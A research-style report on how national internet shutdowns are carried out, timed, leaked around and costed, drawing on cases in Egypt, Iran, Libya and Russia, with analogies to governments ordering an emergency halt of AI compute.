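Operators obey because the state can punish their staff, withdraw their licences and physically access their equipment. The state also has only a few companies to deal with, and it can tell at once whether they have obeyed, because anyone with a phone can check whether the network is down. These reasons have little to do with telecommunications itself.

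| Condition | Telecom operator | AI developer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff within the state's reach | Many, in every country it serves | Mostly in its home country | Wherever it runs data centres |
| A licence to lose | Almost always | Seldom one comparable to a telecom licence | Seldom, though its sites need permits and power |
| Few companies | Usually a handful per country | Few train the largest models, many run smaller ones | A few very large ones and many smaller ones |
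| Equipment within reach | Yes, masts and cables are local | Often in another company's building, sometimes abroad | Yes, for sites on the state's territory |
| Disobedience easy to see | Yes | For access suspension only | For power-down, but hardly for a workload stop |

A developer's home government is in a strong position on most of these points. The executives and engineers are within its jurisdiction, and it would have to contact only a few companies to reach the largest training runs. The missing licence matters less than it may seem, because a company can comply without one, as Anthropic did when it received its order in June 2026.

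Other governments have much less influence over a foreign developer. Marsden describes the same difference in 2011. Vodafone had withdrawn from the Global Network Initiative because, unlike Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, it had many employees and expensive equipment in the countries concerned, which made it harder to oppose their governments. An AI developer that has only users in a country is in the same position as the internet companies. It risks losing a market if it refuses to obey, but nobody there can arrest its engineers or switch off its chips. A cloud provider with a data centre in the country is much more like Vodafone.

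Vodafone's practical argument would also apply to a data centre on the state's own territory. If officials can cut the power anyway, the operator has good reason to stop the work when ordered, because its engineers can then save the model weights and shut the machines down in an orderly way. Operators are therefore fairly likely to comply with an emergency stop.

An AI developer ordered into a long pause would have far more reason to resist or leave the country than Vodafone had. Vodafone gave up five days of data service in one country, while the developer might have to give up much of its business for months. Telenor could leave Myanmar only by selling its network, but a developer could copy its weights to another country and carry on if it found enough chips there.

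## How is a country disconnected, and how fast?

An operator can carry out a shutdown order by withdrawing its addresses from the internet's routing system, discarding traffic at the border, switching off mobile service, or cutting the power or a cable. In the best-measured national shutdowns, most of the connection took between 20 minutes and about five hours to disappear, which was generally less time than the government had taken to decide on the shutdown.

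### How a national network joins the internet

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each with its own blocks of numerical addresses. Each network sends its neighbours route announcements listing the blocks they can reach through it. The neighbours pass these on, using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), until routers worldwide have a path to each block. The routers then forward data along those paths in small packets. Routing and forwarding are separate processes, so engineers can stop one and leave the other working.

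An operator that doesn't have its own foreign connection buys access from one that does. In some countries, only one or two companies are licensed to carry traffic across the border, which makes them choke points because every other operator has to go through them.

### Four ways to cut the connection

When a network withdraws its route announcements, routers elsewhere lose their path to its addresses. Engineers can do this remotely, but it makes everyone who uses those addresses unreachable, and anyone abroad who collects routing data can see it happen. The cut may also block traffic in only one direction. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, by Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, reports that during Egypt's 2011 shutdown some infected computers kept sending packets that reached a monitoring system at the University of California San Diego, although no reply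 could get back to them.

Tampering with routes can also disrupt access in other countries. Iran once issued false route announcements to block Iranians' access to pornographic websites. A configuration error let the announcements spread abroad and took the sites offline for the whole internet, according to *The geopolitics behind the routes data travels* (2019).

A second method is to leave the routes announced and set the routers at the border to discard packets. The country then looks connected in the routing data, but traffic sent there never arrives. Engineers can write rules that let approved users through and block everyone else. To detect the shutdown from outside, researchers have to send test packets and wait for replies, or measure the traffic leaving the country.

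A third method is to cut only mobile data. During Iran's protests of September 2022, mobile operators switched off data every night for around two weeks, for about 100 hours in total, according to *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* by IODA, an outage-monitoring project at the Georgia Institute of Technology. IODA says that leaving fixed lines on limited the economic and political damage.

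Finally, someone can turn off the equipment or cut a cable. Dainotti and colleagues point out that this usually means sending people to sites that may be far apart. Disconnection is easier where the cables meet in one place. Most if not all of Egypt's undersea cables led to a single building, the Ramses Exchange, and Libya had only two, both ending in Tripoli.

Elsewhere, losing a cable may have very little effect. When an Iranian state operator lost its link through Turkey in October 2012, its traffic took another route, as shown in *Internet Infrastructure* by Cowie (2013), chief technology officer of the routing-monitoring company Renesys. Physical damage is also hard to distinguish from a deliberate cut. Explanations for Syria's national blackouts between 2011 and 2013 included a government order, terrorists and a faulty cable.

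### Timed cases

The table below gives local times. The times for Egypt come from Dainotti and colleagues' routing data. Those for Iran in 2019 come from *Iran's nation-wide Internet blackout* (2019) by OONI, a project that measures censorship. Those for Iran in 2026 come from two companies that observe a large amount of internet traffic, Cloudflare (Belson, 2026, *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown*) and Kentik (Madory, 2026, *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*). Russia, the decentralised case, is not strictly comparable because the government blocked platforms and did not disconnect the country. Its dates come from Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre.

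| Case | Order | First loss | Near-total loss | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Alleged warning to mobile operators on 23 January | 27 January, 22:24 | 28 January, 00:34; one more operator on 31 January, 22:46 | 2 February, mostly between 11:29 and 11:56 |
| Iran, 2019 | Time unknown | 16 November, about 17:30 | 16 November, about 22:30 | Gradual, from 21 November |
| Iran, January 2026 | Time unknown | 8 January, 15:12 for a minor set of addresses; 20:00 for most traffic | 8 January, 22:15 | Partial, from about 25 January |
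| Russia, 2022 (platforms only) | From 26 February | From 26 February, starting with Twitter | Facebook 3 March, Twitter 4 March, Instagram 13 March; uneven between operators | None by the end of 2025 |

Egypt's routing record is the most detailed. At 22:00 on 27 January, 2,928 Egyptian address blocks were visible from abroad. The first 15 disappeared at 22:24, and over the next two hours the total missing rose to 236. From 00:12, about 2,500 more disappeared within 20 minutes. By 01:30 only 176 were left, or 6% of the original number.

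Scientific American reported that Egypt's main operators dropped out one after another, about three minutes apart on average. According to Discover's *How Egypt Shut Down the Web*, Cowie thought this looked like people getting phone calls one at a time, with the dominant operator going first. Dainotti and colleagues are more cautious, because the order in which routes disappear is not a reliable guide to the order of the decisions. But if Cowie was right, a government can disconnect most of a country in 20 minutes by phoning a handful of companies, without an automatic kill switch.

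Cutting off the rest took much longer. Noor, the operator that the Egyptian stock exchange used, kept its 83 address blocks online for nearly four more days, and then all of them went offline almost at once. When service returned on 2 February, more than 2,500 blocks reappeared within 27 minutes.

The blocking in Russia took two weeks partly for political reasons, since the authorities slowed Twitter before blocking it and dealt with the platforms one after another. The variation between networks is better evidence of decentralisation than the time taken, because each operator carries out the blocks on its own.

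### How Iran changed its method

Iran's 2019 shutdown depended on many separate operators. The three large mobile companies went offline at about 17:30 on 16 November, the day after protests over fuel prices began. Fixed-line companies followed between 20:30 and 22:30, using different methods. The Information Technology Company, for example, kept announcing its routes while its traffic fell to almost nothing. OONI concluded that the operators had probably enforced the blackout independently.

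*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) compares the routing data for 2019 with later shutdowns. In 2019 the share of Iran's address blocks that networks announced to the world fell from 85.1% to 62.3% on 20 November and 54.7% the next day, by which time operators had withdrawn about 440 blocks. Most of these withdrawals came days after the traffic had stopped, so by this measure they reinforced a blackout that was already in place. In OONI's data, however, a third of the announced address space disappeared on the first afternoon. The results probably differ because Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count a block as announced even if only part of it is.

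In the shutdowns of 2022 and 2026, between 80% and 88% of Iran's address blocks stayed announced throughout. Operators leave 12% to 20% unannounced even in normal times, so this was nearly all of the blocks they usually announce. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka attribute these shutdowns to the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), the state company that runs Iran's main international gateway. TIC's routers discarded traffic at the gateway without withdrawing the routes.

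The 2022 figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because that year's nightly cuts affected only mobile networks and the two researchers used snapshots from about 03:30 local time, outside the curfew hours. The curfews did appear in IODA's routing data. The first clear case of a nationwide cut at the border with the routes intact is from June 2025, during the war with Israel. The authorities gave false answers to requests for foreign websites, allowed only approved services and inspected packets to find circumvention tools. Traffic to and from the rest of the world fell by about 90%, according to Filterwatch (2025), an Iranian digital-rights project.

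On 8 January 2026, TIC first withdrew the routes for IPv6, a newer system of addresses that normally carries less than 1% of the traffic into Iran, so few people would have noticed. The main cut began at 20:00, and traffic fell by nearly 90% in half an hour. By 22:15 it was close to zero, although about 98% of the older IPv4 address space was still announced. TIC disconnected from some of its foreign partners, including the Russian state operator Rostelecom, only after traffic had collapsed.

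The losses were similar across largely unrelated companies. Between 7 and 16 January, the number of visible devices fell by 98.7% at state telecom companies, 95.5% at commercial internet providers and 94.4% on mobile infrastructure. This is what one would expect if a single gateway had stopped everyone's traffic.

According to Madory, the authorities kept the IPv4 routes up so that TIC could open the border for approved people and services and keep it closed for the rest. Withdrawing the routes would have made Iran completely unreachable, as happened in Egypt.

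The new method also makes shutdowns harder to observe. When service returned on 26 May, after a second blackout of 86 days, the share of announced blocks changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka detected the restoration by sending test packets from five cities, which about 430 blocks began to answer within a single 18-hour window.

Scans of the internet for active devices were misleading. After each of the two blackouts, they found about 3.6 times as many devices in Iran as before, but nearly all the extra ones were fake. Equipment at the gateway was responding for addresses that had no device behind them, including some that no device can have. This is a good reason not to rely on one kind of measurement to verify a shutdown from abroad or a halt to AI compute.

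### The years of building behind the gateway

Iran could change its method because nearly all of its foreign traffic goes through TIC. The country first connected to the internet in the 1990s through a research institute, IPM, which still has a separate link that mainly serves universities. TIC began carrying traffic years later. The government also controls all the major telecom operators in one way or another, according to Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*.

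The other part of the system is a domestic network that can run without the rest of the internet. A senior official announced plans for this National Information Network in 2011. The next year Madory and another researcher, Collin Anderson, mapped an early version from servers inside the country. It used addresses that do not work on the public internet, so nobody abroad could connect to it. The authorities officially launched the network in August 2016, four years later than first reported.

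During the 2019 shutdown, most Iranians could still use websites hosted on the domestic network, though some told OONI that the network did not work properly without the wider internet. The domestic network also stayed largely operational in June 2025. A government that can keep banks and its own offices online can sustain a longer shutdown.

In January 2026 Iran's authorities cut off the domestic network as well. Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) reports that they did so on the first day, along with mobile phones, landlines and the SIM cards that give privileged users unrestricted access. IODA cites a Project Ainita report that the shutdown looked rushed, because the domestic network and the privileged SIM cards had stayed on in 2025. Aceto and colleagues instead describe it as a deliberate attempt to isolate people. Outside measurements cannot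 show which explanation is right, but approved services began to return by about 18 January, so the government evidently did not want them off for long.

### Do fewer choke points make a shutdown faster?

In 2012 Cowie counted the operators in each country that connect directly to a foreign operator. In Gizmodo's *Could an Internet Blackout Happen In Your Country*, he described this count as roughly the number of phone calls a government would have to make to disconnect the country. In 2013 he searched more than 40 billion routing messages for national outages of at least 90% since January 2012.

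| International operators | Countries in 2012 | Examples | Countries with an outage of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 61 | Syria, Libya, Ethiopia | 12 |
| 3 to 9 | 72 | Egypt, Iran, Pakistan | 3 |
| 10 to 39 | 58 | India, China, Afghanistan | 2 |
| 40 or more | About 32 | United States, Canada, Netherlands | 0 |

Countries with only one or two international operators were the most vulnerable. But this tested how fragile networks were, and only partly how exposed they were to deliberate shutdowns. Many of the 12 countries in the first row are small islands, and undersea cable problems or maintenance caused the two outages in the third row. Extra cables also don't help much when a government wants to disconnect a country. Cuba opened two undersea links in 2013, but a single company still controlled its international connections.

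Afghanistan is a reason not to rely on the ranking. Cowie wrote in 2012 that the government in Kabul was "powerless" to turn off the national internet, because service came from several satellite companies and three neighbouring countries. But in September 2025 the Taliban government shut it down nationwide for two days (Schneier on Security, *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns*, 2025). The network may have become more centralised by then, or operators may have been easier to intimidate than their number suggested. If every operator obeys, the number a government has to call is a poor measure of how hard a shutdown is.

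Later researchers have tried to measure each operator's importance. One measure, National Chokepoint Potential, estimates the share of routes into a country that each network on its border could intercept. *Quantifying Nations Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (2021) estimates the share of a country's addresses that depend on each company carrying its international traffic, which is probably a better guide to how many people a cut would affect. CAIDA, an internet research centre in San Diego, notes that Cowie's count covers only one scenario, in which a government forces local operators to close their international links. None of these measures estimates how long a shutdown takes.

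The timed shutdowns provide a rough test of Cowie's ranking. In Libya, a single state operator announced 12 of the country's 13 registered address blocks, and all 12 disappeared within a few minutes on the night of 18 February 2011. Egypt and Iran were in the same class, but most of Egypt's routes disappeared in 20 minutes, while Iran's 2019 shutdown took about five hours. Iran's main cut in 2026 took two and a quarter hours even with the central gateway, though most of the traffic stopped in the first 30 minutes.

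So having fewer choke points probably makes a shutdown faster, but the difference between Egypt and Iran must have another cause. Having fewer choke points seems to matter more for how complete a shutdown is. Libya's state operator cut off nearly everything at once, Egypt's government needed four days to reach the last significant operator, and Russia's blocks have never been uniform. Four countries are too few to be confident about any of this.

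### What practice does

Shutdowns during school exams are the closest thing to a regular drill. The Internet Society's count of them rose from 17 in 2019 to 85 in 2024, then fell in 2025. They are most notable in Algeria, India, Iraq and Syria. Officials know the exam timetable in advance, so operators can prepare for both the cut and the restoration. By exam day, the authorities have already made the decision, and the engineers only have to repeat what they did last time.

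There is some evidence that practice makes a shutdown more orderly. OONI contrasts Iran's staggered blackout of 2019 with those in Syria and Iraq, where all the signals dropped at once. But Cowie counted only one or two international operators in Syria, so its signals could have dropped together without any practice. A better test would compare the first and latest exam shutdowns in one country. Even a well-practised exam shutdown may not prevent cheating, since students can use an ordinary phone call and a hidden earpiece.

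Some governments appear to have tested their methods during a crisis. On the second night of Libya's shutdowns in February 2011, the state operator withdrew its routes for only about an hour, but the outage lasted until morning. Dainotti and colleagues infer that engineers had started discarding packets and restored the routes once that worked. They believe this was a trial. The authorities apparently used the same technique in a later outage of nearly four days.

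Iran's engineers also seem to have been preparing before 8 January 2026. Local outages and slowdowns began on 29 December. On the network of Irancell, a mobile operator, the share of web requests using the newest version of HTTP fell from as much as 40% to 5% on 31 December. MahsaNet, an anti-censorship group, took this as a sign that the authorities were introducing stricter filters. Despite all this preparation and the experience of three earlier national shutdowns, the domestic network went down as well.

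### The time to decide and the time to execute

The main part of the cut took minutes in Libya and Egypt, and hours in Iran. The lead-up was longer. Libya's first nightly cut came a day after major protests spread across the country, and Iran's 2019 shutdown came a day after protests began. Egypt's operators allegedly had more than four days' warning. In 2026, about ten days passed between the first local disruptions in Iran and the national shutdown.

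It is unclear how much of the earlier period officials spent deciding. They may have decided early and waited for the protests to grow, or used the time to prepare. Researchers can use routing data to time a network failure to the second, but not to tell when officials decided to cause it. A fast cut therefore doesn't prove that a government could respond quickly to a danger it had not foreseen.

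An emergency stop to AI compute would face the same problem. If the order went to a few companies whose engineers already knew what to switch off, carrying it out would probably take less time than agreeing to issue it. Without that preparation, the order might well stop too much. Discarding packets is a standard function of network equipment, but Iran's shutdown of January 2026 still took down services that the government had spent years making independent of the internet. A developer with an hour to stop one dangerous model might have to switch off everything else running on the same chips.

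## How much gets through a shutdown?

Even a very thorough shutdown lets some communication through. The leakage rate is the amount that gets through during the shutdown divided by the amount that gets through on an ordinary day. At the deepest stages of Iran's two blackouts of 2026, researchers abroad could typically reach between 1% and 3% of the usual number of machines, and only 0.4% on the worst day. Traffic fell to well below 1% of its usual level. Estimates of how many people could still get online are rough, but they are also mostly below 1%.

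### Machines, traffic or people?

Researchers outside a country usually count machines, because they can send test messages to the country's internet addresses and see which ones reply. But a server that replies may have no users, and one address may serve many mobile phones. Traffic volume is a closer measure of what people do online, but video makes up much of it, so a country where people can only send short texts will look almost completely disconnected. A government that wants to silence people cares most about how many of them can get online, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

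In the table below, the machine counts come from Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka. The January figures for test messages and traffic come from Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026). Aceto and colleagues collected the spring figures for both. NetBlocks is an organisation that monitors internet disruptions.

| Unit | January 2026 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines visible in daily scans | About 2% | About 1% |
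| Monitors' estimates of connectivity | About 3% (IODA, from test messages) | About 1% (NetBlocks) |
| Traffic seen by Cloudflare | A fraction of 1% | Under 0.1% |
| People able to get online | Unknown | Unknown, probably well under 1% |

The leakage rate can vary much more than this depending on what is measured. During Iran's less complete shutdown of June 2025, international traffic fell by about 90%, so about 10% still got through. But according to Filterwatch, Psiphon, a tool for getting round censorship, kept 1.5 million users in Iran, about a third of its usual number.

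The measures diverged again when service returned on 26 May 2026. Traffic that day reached only 40% of the year's maximum, according to Cloudflare (2026). Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring May 2026* (2026) reports that the number of connected devices rose sharply while traffic per device fell to its lowest level on record. Part of the fall in traffic per device may not be real, because many of the devices visible from abroad were fake.

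People can also disagree about which of two shutdowns was worse. The spring blackout looks more severe than January's in counts of machines reachable from abroad. But on the 20th day of the spring blackout, Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, the non-profit behind Filterwatch, told The Jerusalem Post that it was less severe. In January the authorities had also cut off the domestic network and phone calls, which scans from abroad do not cover.

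### What the scans of Iran found

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, of Carleton University, made the most detailed count. They counted the Iranian addresses that replied to daily scans of the whole internet by Censys, a security company, on 178 days between 1 January and 30 June 2026. They compared the results with routing records. From April they also sent test messages to one address in each of 4,417 Iranian address blocks from servers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York. As a control, they looked at Turkey, where the count stayed between about 1.3 and 1.5 million, so a change in how Censys scans cannot explain the collapse in Iran.

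Before the first blackout, the scans showed about 935,000 machines in Iran. By 24 January there were about 19,000, or 2.0% of the original number. In the second blackout, the count settled between 10,000 and 11,000 from late March to early April, or about 1.1% to 1.2% of the original number.

These counts are too high, because Censys keeps a machine on its list for up to 72 hours after it stops replying. On 18 March, the lowest day, it listed 9,873 machines, but only about 3,700 were still active, which is 0.4% of the January baseline. The delay also makes the shutdown appear to start a day or two late in the raw counts. On 1 March Censys listed 3.4 million machines, but 99.1% of them had already stopped replying.

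The false replies from Iran's gateway caused a much larger error. When the count reached about 3.6 times the baseline after each blackout, about 89% of the apparent machines gave the same empty reply to one type of query. False replies also increased in the middle of the second blackout, as the count rose from about 11,000 on 6 April to about 73,000 on 19 May. The rise looked like a gradual reopening, but the test messages from the five cities showed no such change. The university networks behind most of the increase produced about 26,500 empty replies, and only a few dozen of their machines were working as web or mail servers.

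The fake machines also inflate the denominator. Most of the 3.4 million machines on the list just before the second blackout did not exist, so dividing by that number would give a leakage rate of only 0.3%. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka avoid this by using the January baseline for both blackouts.

Some of the machines that appeared to stay online had never been behind Iran's gateway. Location databases placed them in Iran, but their traffic went through networks abroad. About 98% of the routes to ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, led to its sites in other countries. The two researchers list, by operator, about 7,150 machines that stayed visible on at least 12 of 14 days in the deepest part of the blackout. About 1,650 of these, or 23%, belonged to ArvanCloud and three other networks that were also reached through routes abroad. Removing them lowers the leakage rate only from a little over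 1% to a little under 1%, but it matters more for working out whom the government had exempted.

Most of the remaining online machines were infrastructure. About 2,500 were in the core network of MCCI, a mobile operator, and others were in hosting companies, the state backbone and the gateway itself. The 1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many households were online.

The test messages are good at detecting a sudden change, but they cannot show what share of a country is connected. About 2% of the address blocks replied during the blackout, and only about 10.5% replied after it ended. Many of the chosen addresses may have had no machine using them, and others may still have been blocked.

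### Who stayed online with permission?

Measurements from abroad often cannot distinguish people the government left connected on purpose from people who got round the shutdown. Aceto and colleagues think the 3% that IODA measured was either measurement error or access for approved users. That figure excludes satellite users, because their traffic does not pass through Iranian networks. So the measured rate is probably mostly exemptions and errors, and satellite access has to be added to it.

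In January the government at first allowed very few exemptions. It cut off many of the privileged, or "white", SIM cards, and even state news agencies were unreachable from abroad, according to Filterwatch's *Starlink's Resilience Despite Interference While Iran Moves Toward a Sustainable Isolation* (2026). The health service went back to paper prescriptions. But some universities regained partial access by the afternoon of 9 January, less than a day after the main cut. Newsrooms and selected businesses followed from 16 January. At the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, applicants had to prove their identity in person and sign a pledge not to misuse the access.

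By the spring, exemptions had become systematic. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) describes a change from blocking a list of forbidden sites to blocking everything except approved users and services. Tehran Bureau puts the number of white SIM cards in the tens of thousands. If there were 50,000, their holders would be about 0.06% of Iran's 90 million people. A newer scheme, Internet Pro, kept approved businesses, technology firms and legal institutions connected, according to Factnameh's *From Blackout to Whitelist*. Modern Ghana's *Inside Iran's new two-tier internet access, as blackout drags on* reports that nobody outside the government knows how many people the scheme covered.

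Some of this access was a reward for supporting the government in public. On 10 March, a government spokesperson said that opportunities would go to "those who can carry our voice further" (Alimardani, 2026, *Iran Wields Wartime Internet Access as a Political Tool*). Five days later the foreign minister appeared on American television over Zoom while millions of Iranians were offline.

The Iranian government extended access to some professions during the shutdown after criticism of the economic damage it was causing, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). A long pause in AI computing would probably prompt requests for exemptions too, and each one granted would leave more chips running.

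### How many people get round a shutdown?

Virtual private networks (VPNs) and similar tools hide which sites a person is visiting, which helps when a government blocks particular services, but they need a working connection. Psiphon, one such tool, had up to six million daily users in Iran before the spring blackout and fewer than 100,000 during it, according to Al-Monitor's *How Iranians are communicating through internet blackout* (2026). It kept less than 2% of its users, compared with about a third in June 2025. Blocking everything except an approved list evidently defeats most of these tools.

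Psiphon's *To Russians with Love* (2026) gives a much higher figure of more than 9.5 million users in Iran on 30 January 2026, which it calls the peak of the restrictions. But the authorities had partly reopened the border three days earlier, so the figure counts people who got round heavy filtering, not a blackout. About half of Psiphon's traffic at the time went through phones and home connections shared by volunteers in the Iranian diaspora. These numbers come from Psiphon, which has an interest in showing that its tool works.

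Satellite terminals bypass the national network. The usual estimate for Iran is about 50,000 Starlink terminals, which Michigan Public (2026) attributes to Ahmad Ahmadian, head of a non-profit that helps Iranians get round censorship. Smugglers bring the terminals in, so no sales records exist to check the estimate against. If every terminal had worked and ten people had shared each one, 500,000 people would have been online, or about 0.6% of the population. The real number was probably lower. Filterwatch reports that volunteers used terminals to connect thousands of people in January.

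Many more Iranians seem to have communicated only within the country. Filterwatch estimates that hundreds of thousands of people, possibly millions, used a decentralised messaging app that ran on Iran's domestic network. Mesh apps do not need even the domestic network, because each phone passes messages to others nearby over Bluetooth. One of them, Noghteha, had more than 72,000 downloads between 8 and 10 January, according to Aceto and colleagues. Downloads are weak evidence of use, and since Iran's international internet connections were cut on the evening of the 8th, many of these downloads probably happened earlier that day or outside Iran. Noghteha is based on Bitchat, an app in which researchers had found serious security flaws.

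Many Ugandans also downloaded Bitchat before the January 2026 election, when their government cut off the internet. A government task force claimed to have blocked the app, but it gave no technical details and nobody has independently confirmed the claim.

There seems to be no good estimate of how many people use foreign SIM cards. These can help people who live close enough to a border to pick up a neighbouring country's signal, but that country can cut them off. Rosson and Anthonio report that the Thai authorities twice ordered cuts to internet, phone and electricity services on the Myanmar side of the border in 2025, as part of a campaign against online fraud. The fraud centres switched to Starlink and their own generators, and sold electricity to local residents at a large markup. The residents had no such alternatives, so the cuts harmed them more than the fraud centres.

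During Tanzania's five-day national blackout around the 2025 election, residents recorded the killing of protesters, and activists used a handful of connections to get the material out in small batches. Nobody knows how many people were involved, but the material was enough for people abroad to learn about some of the killings before the blackout ended.

### Do countermeasures against satellite internet work?

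Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 cases in seven countries in 2025 in which authorities or armed groups cut off satellite internet, up from four in 2024. Eight were in Myanmar, where the perpetrators closed cafés that offered Starlink, arrested owners and confiscated equipment. In one of the few cases where anyone has quantified the effect, Syria's communications ministry seized terminals, cutting off more than 5,000 people. In Houthi-controlled parts of Yemen, the authorities ordered residents to hand over their equipment and later carried out threats to confiscate it.

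Jamming interferes with the radio signal between the terminal and the satellite. From the night of 11 January, Starlink users in parts of Tehran lost between 10% and 40% of their data packets, while other areas had no interference, according to Filterwatch. Tech Policy Press' *What Iran's Internet Shutdown Reveals About Starlink* gives losses of 30% to 80% and attributes them to false GPS signals. A terminal needs GPS to find its location before it can connect to a satellite, according to Supercluster. A user who loses 40% of packets can still be online, because computers resend the missing ones. Short messages often arrive eventually, but video calls and web browsing may become unusable.

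Iranian officials have given conflicting accounts of how well they can block Starlink. The head of the National Cyberspace Centre, Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, claimed that January's operation against the terminals had been completely successful, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Filterwatch's observation that Starlink stayed usable despite the interference. On 30 September, a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink became widespread, the state would have to cut off the country's electricity to keep people offline. Digital Impact Lab interprets his statement as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals, some of which could run on batteries or generators anyway (*Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, 2026).

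In Iran, owning a terminal can lead to six months to two years in prison, and importing more than ten can lead to up to ten years, according to Euronews (2026). Using one to act against the state may carry the death penalty. Several people told DW that the black-market price of a Starlink kit rose from about $1,000 to more than $5,000. The crackdown probably contributed to this, but so did demand created by the blackout. Activists say the number of terminals kept growing after parliament banned them in 2025.

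A government can also put pressure on the satellite company, as Chad's did by demanding permit fees. Iran's legal protests against SpaceX have had no comparable effect, and activists say that the company waived its fees for Iranian users in January. Chad may have had more leverage because SpaceX had a lawful business to protect there and none in Iran. SpaceX can switch off a terminal wherever it is, so satellite internet still has a choke point, but the Iranian government does not control it.

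Abolhassan Firouzabadi, a former head of Iran's cyberspace centre, expects satellites to leave governments unable to cut internet access within two or three years, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's former cyber chief says internet shutdown tool will soon be beyond* (2026). Newer satellites can connect directly to ordinary phones, which would make users harder to jam or trace. Lawfare cautions that this service is at an early stage, and Aceto and colleagues found no reports of anyone using it during the January blackout.

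### When does 1% matter?

A leakage rate of 1% is probably low enough for a government trying to stop a protest from growing, because organisers need to reach large numbers of people and most of them are offline. The remaining connections may even help the government if it has chosen who gets them.

A low rate is much less useful when a few connections are enough to do what the government wants to prevent. The Tanzanian activists needed only an occasional link to send their recordings abroad, and the fraud centres in Myanmar needed only enough satellite capacity for themselves. In *Pulling the Plug*, an opinion article for OODA Loop, Emilio Iasiello similarly argues that a blackout may stop less skilled cyberattackers, but that capable ones have often broken into a network long before and can continue working inside it.

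An order to stop one AI training run is closer to these cases than to the suppression of a protest. Switching off 99% of AI chips would achieve very little if the run was using the other 1%. Chips left running would be a much bigger problem for a halt to training if they were linked together in a single exempt or hidden data centre than if they were scattered in ones and twos, whereas satellite terminals are useful even when scattered across a country. Inference needs fewer chips, so even a very small number left running could be enough.

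## What do shutdowns cost, and how long can they last?

Estimates of what a shutdown costs vary widely. For Iran's shutdown of spring 2026, two standard methods give figures ranging from $0.9 billion to $18.7 billion. How long a government maintains a shutdown seems to depend less on the total cost than on which services stop and whether the people who lose money can influence the decision.

### How researchers put a price on a shutdown

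The simplest method treats a shutdown as a pause in the digital part of the economy. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, starts from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year:

direct loss = annual GDP × (days of shutdown ÷ 365) × digital economy's share of GDP

For a regional shutdown, he also multiplies by the share of the population affected, and for a mobile-only shutdown, by the share with mobile subscriptions. He then adds 1.54 times the direct loss for knock-on effects, based on a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports 1.54 others. For a one-week outage across the United States, the direct loss is about $21 billion and the total is $54 billion.

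The total in West's title covers 81 shutdowns in the year to June 2016. Blocked apps accounted for $1.04 billion of it, more than any other type of shutdown. He calculates their cost using 0.23% of GDP, an American estimate of what free services such as Google, Facebook and Wikipedia add to the economy. He applies the full rate even where the government blocked only internet voice calls, as in Morocco.

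Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned, uses studies of how much internet use adds to economic growth to estimate what shutdowns cost. The estimated daily loss per 10 million people is $23.6 million in a highly connected country, $6.6 million in a moderately connected one and $0.6 million in a poorly connected one. Deloitte says these figures may be too high for very short shutdowns, because the underlying studies measured growth over longer periods. It expects long or repeated shutdowns to do much more damage, as businesses lose confidence and invest less.

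The Internet Society's NetLoss calculator estimates the economic cost of shutdowns from past data. Governments often cut the internet during unrest, and unrest itself harms the economy, so the two effects are hard to separate. The Internet Society (2025) tries to separate them by first predicting shutdowns from conflicts, elections and previous shutdowns, then estimating how output changes with the predicted number of shutdown days. This works only if elections and earlier shutdowns affect the economy solely by making a new shutdown more likely. That is doubtful, since investors often wait for an election result, and an earlier shutdown may already have deterred some of them.

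NetLoss produces much lower figures. In its worked example, a 10-day total shutdown in India in 2021 costs $83 million, or about 0.03% of the country's output over those days. The Internet Society estimates that a one-day shutdown of Italy would cost close to $5 million, whereas Deloitte estimates $141 million for an imaginary rich country with about the same population. This is probably partly because NetLoss uses annual output, so it doesn't count a purchase delayed until the following month as a loss.

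The NetLoss formula also, oddly, multiplies the loss by the share of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type, which was 35% in the Indian example. Its estimate for the same 10 days would have been nearly three times as high if nobody had blocked individual services that year.

### One shutdown, two methods

Iran's second shutdown of 2026 lasted 86 days. DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) gives 88 days, counting from the first restrictions on 28 February.

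For West's method, ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) provides the International Monetary Fund's GDP figure of $371.2 billion and an official estimate that the digital economy makes up about 4% of GDP. For Deloitte's method, bne IntelliNews reports that 73 million of Iran's 92 million people use the internet. That is 79.3%, almost exactly on Deloitte's boundary between medium and high connectivity, so the table shows both. Deloitte also gives example losses as a share of GDP, which lead to very different results for Iran.

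| Method | Calculation | Loss per day | Loss over 86 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, direct loss | 4% of daily GDP | $41m | $3.5bn |
| West, with knock-on effects | Direct loss × 2.54 | $103m | $8.9bn |
| Deloitte, medium, by population | 9.2 × $6.6m | $61m | $5.2bn |
| Deloitte, high, by population | 9.2 × $23.6m | $217m | $18.7bn |
| Deloitte, medium, by GDP | 1% of daily GDP | $10m | $0.9bn |
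| Deloitte, high, by GDP | 1.9% of daily GDP | $19m | $1.7bn |

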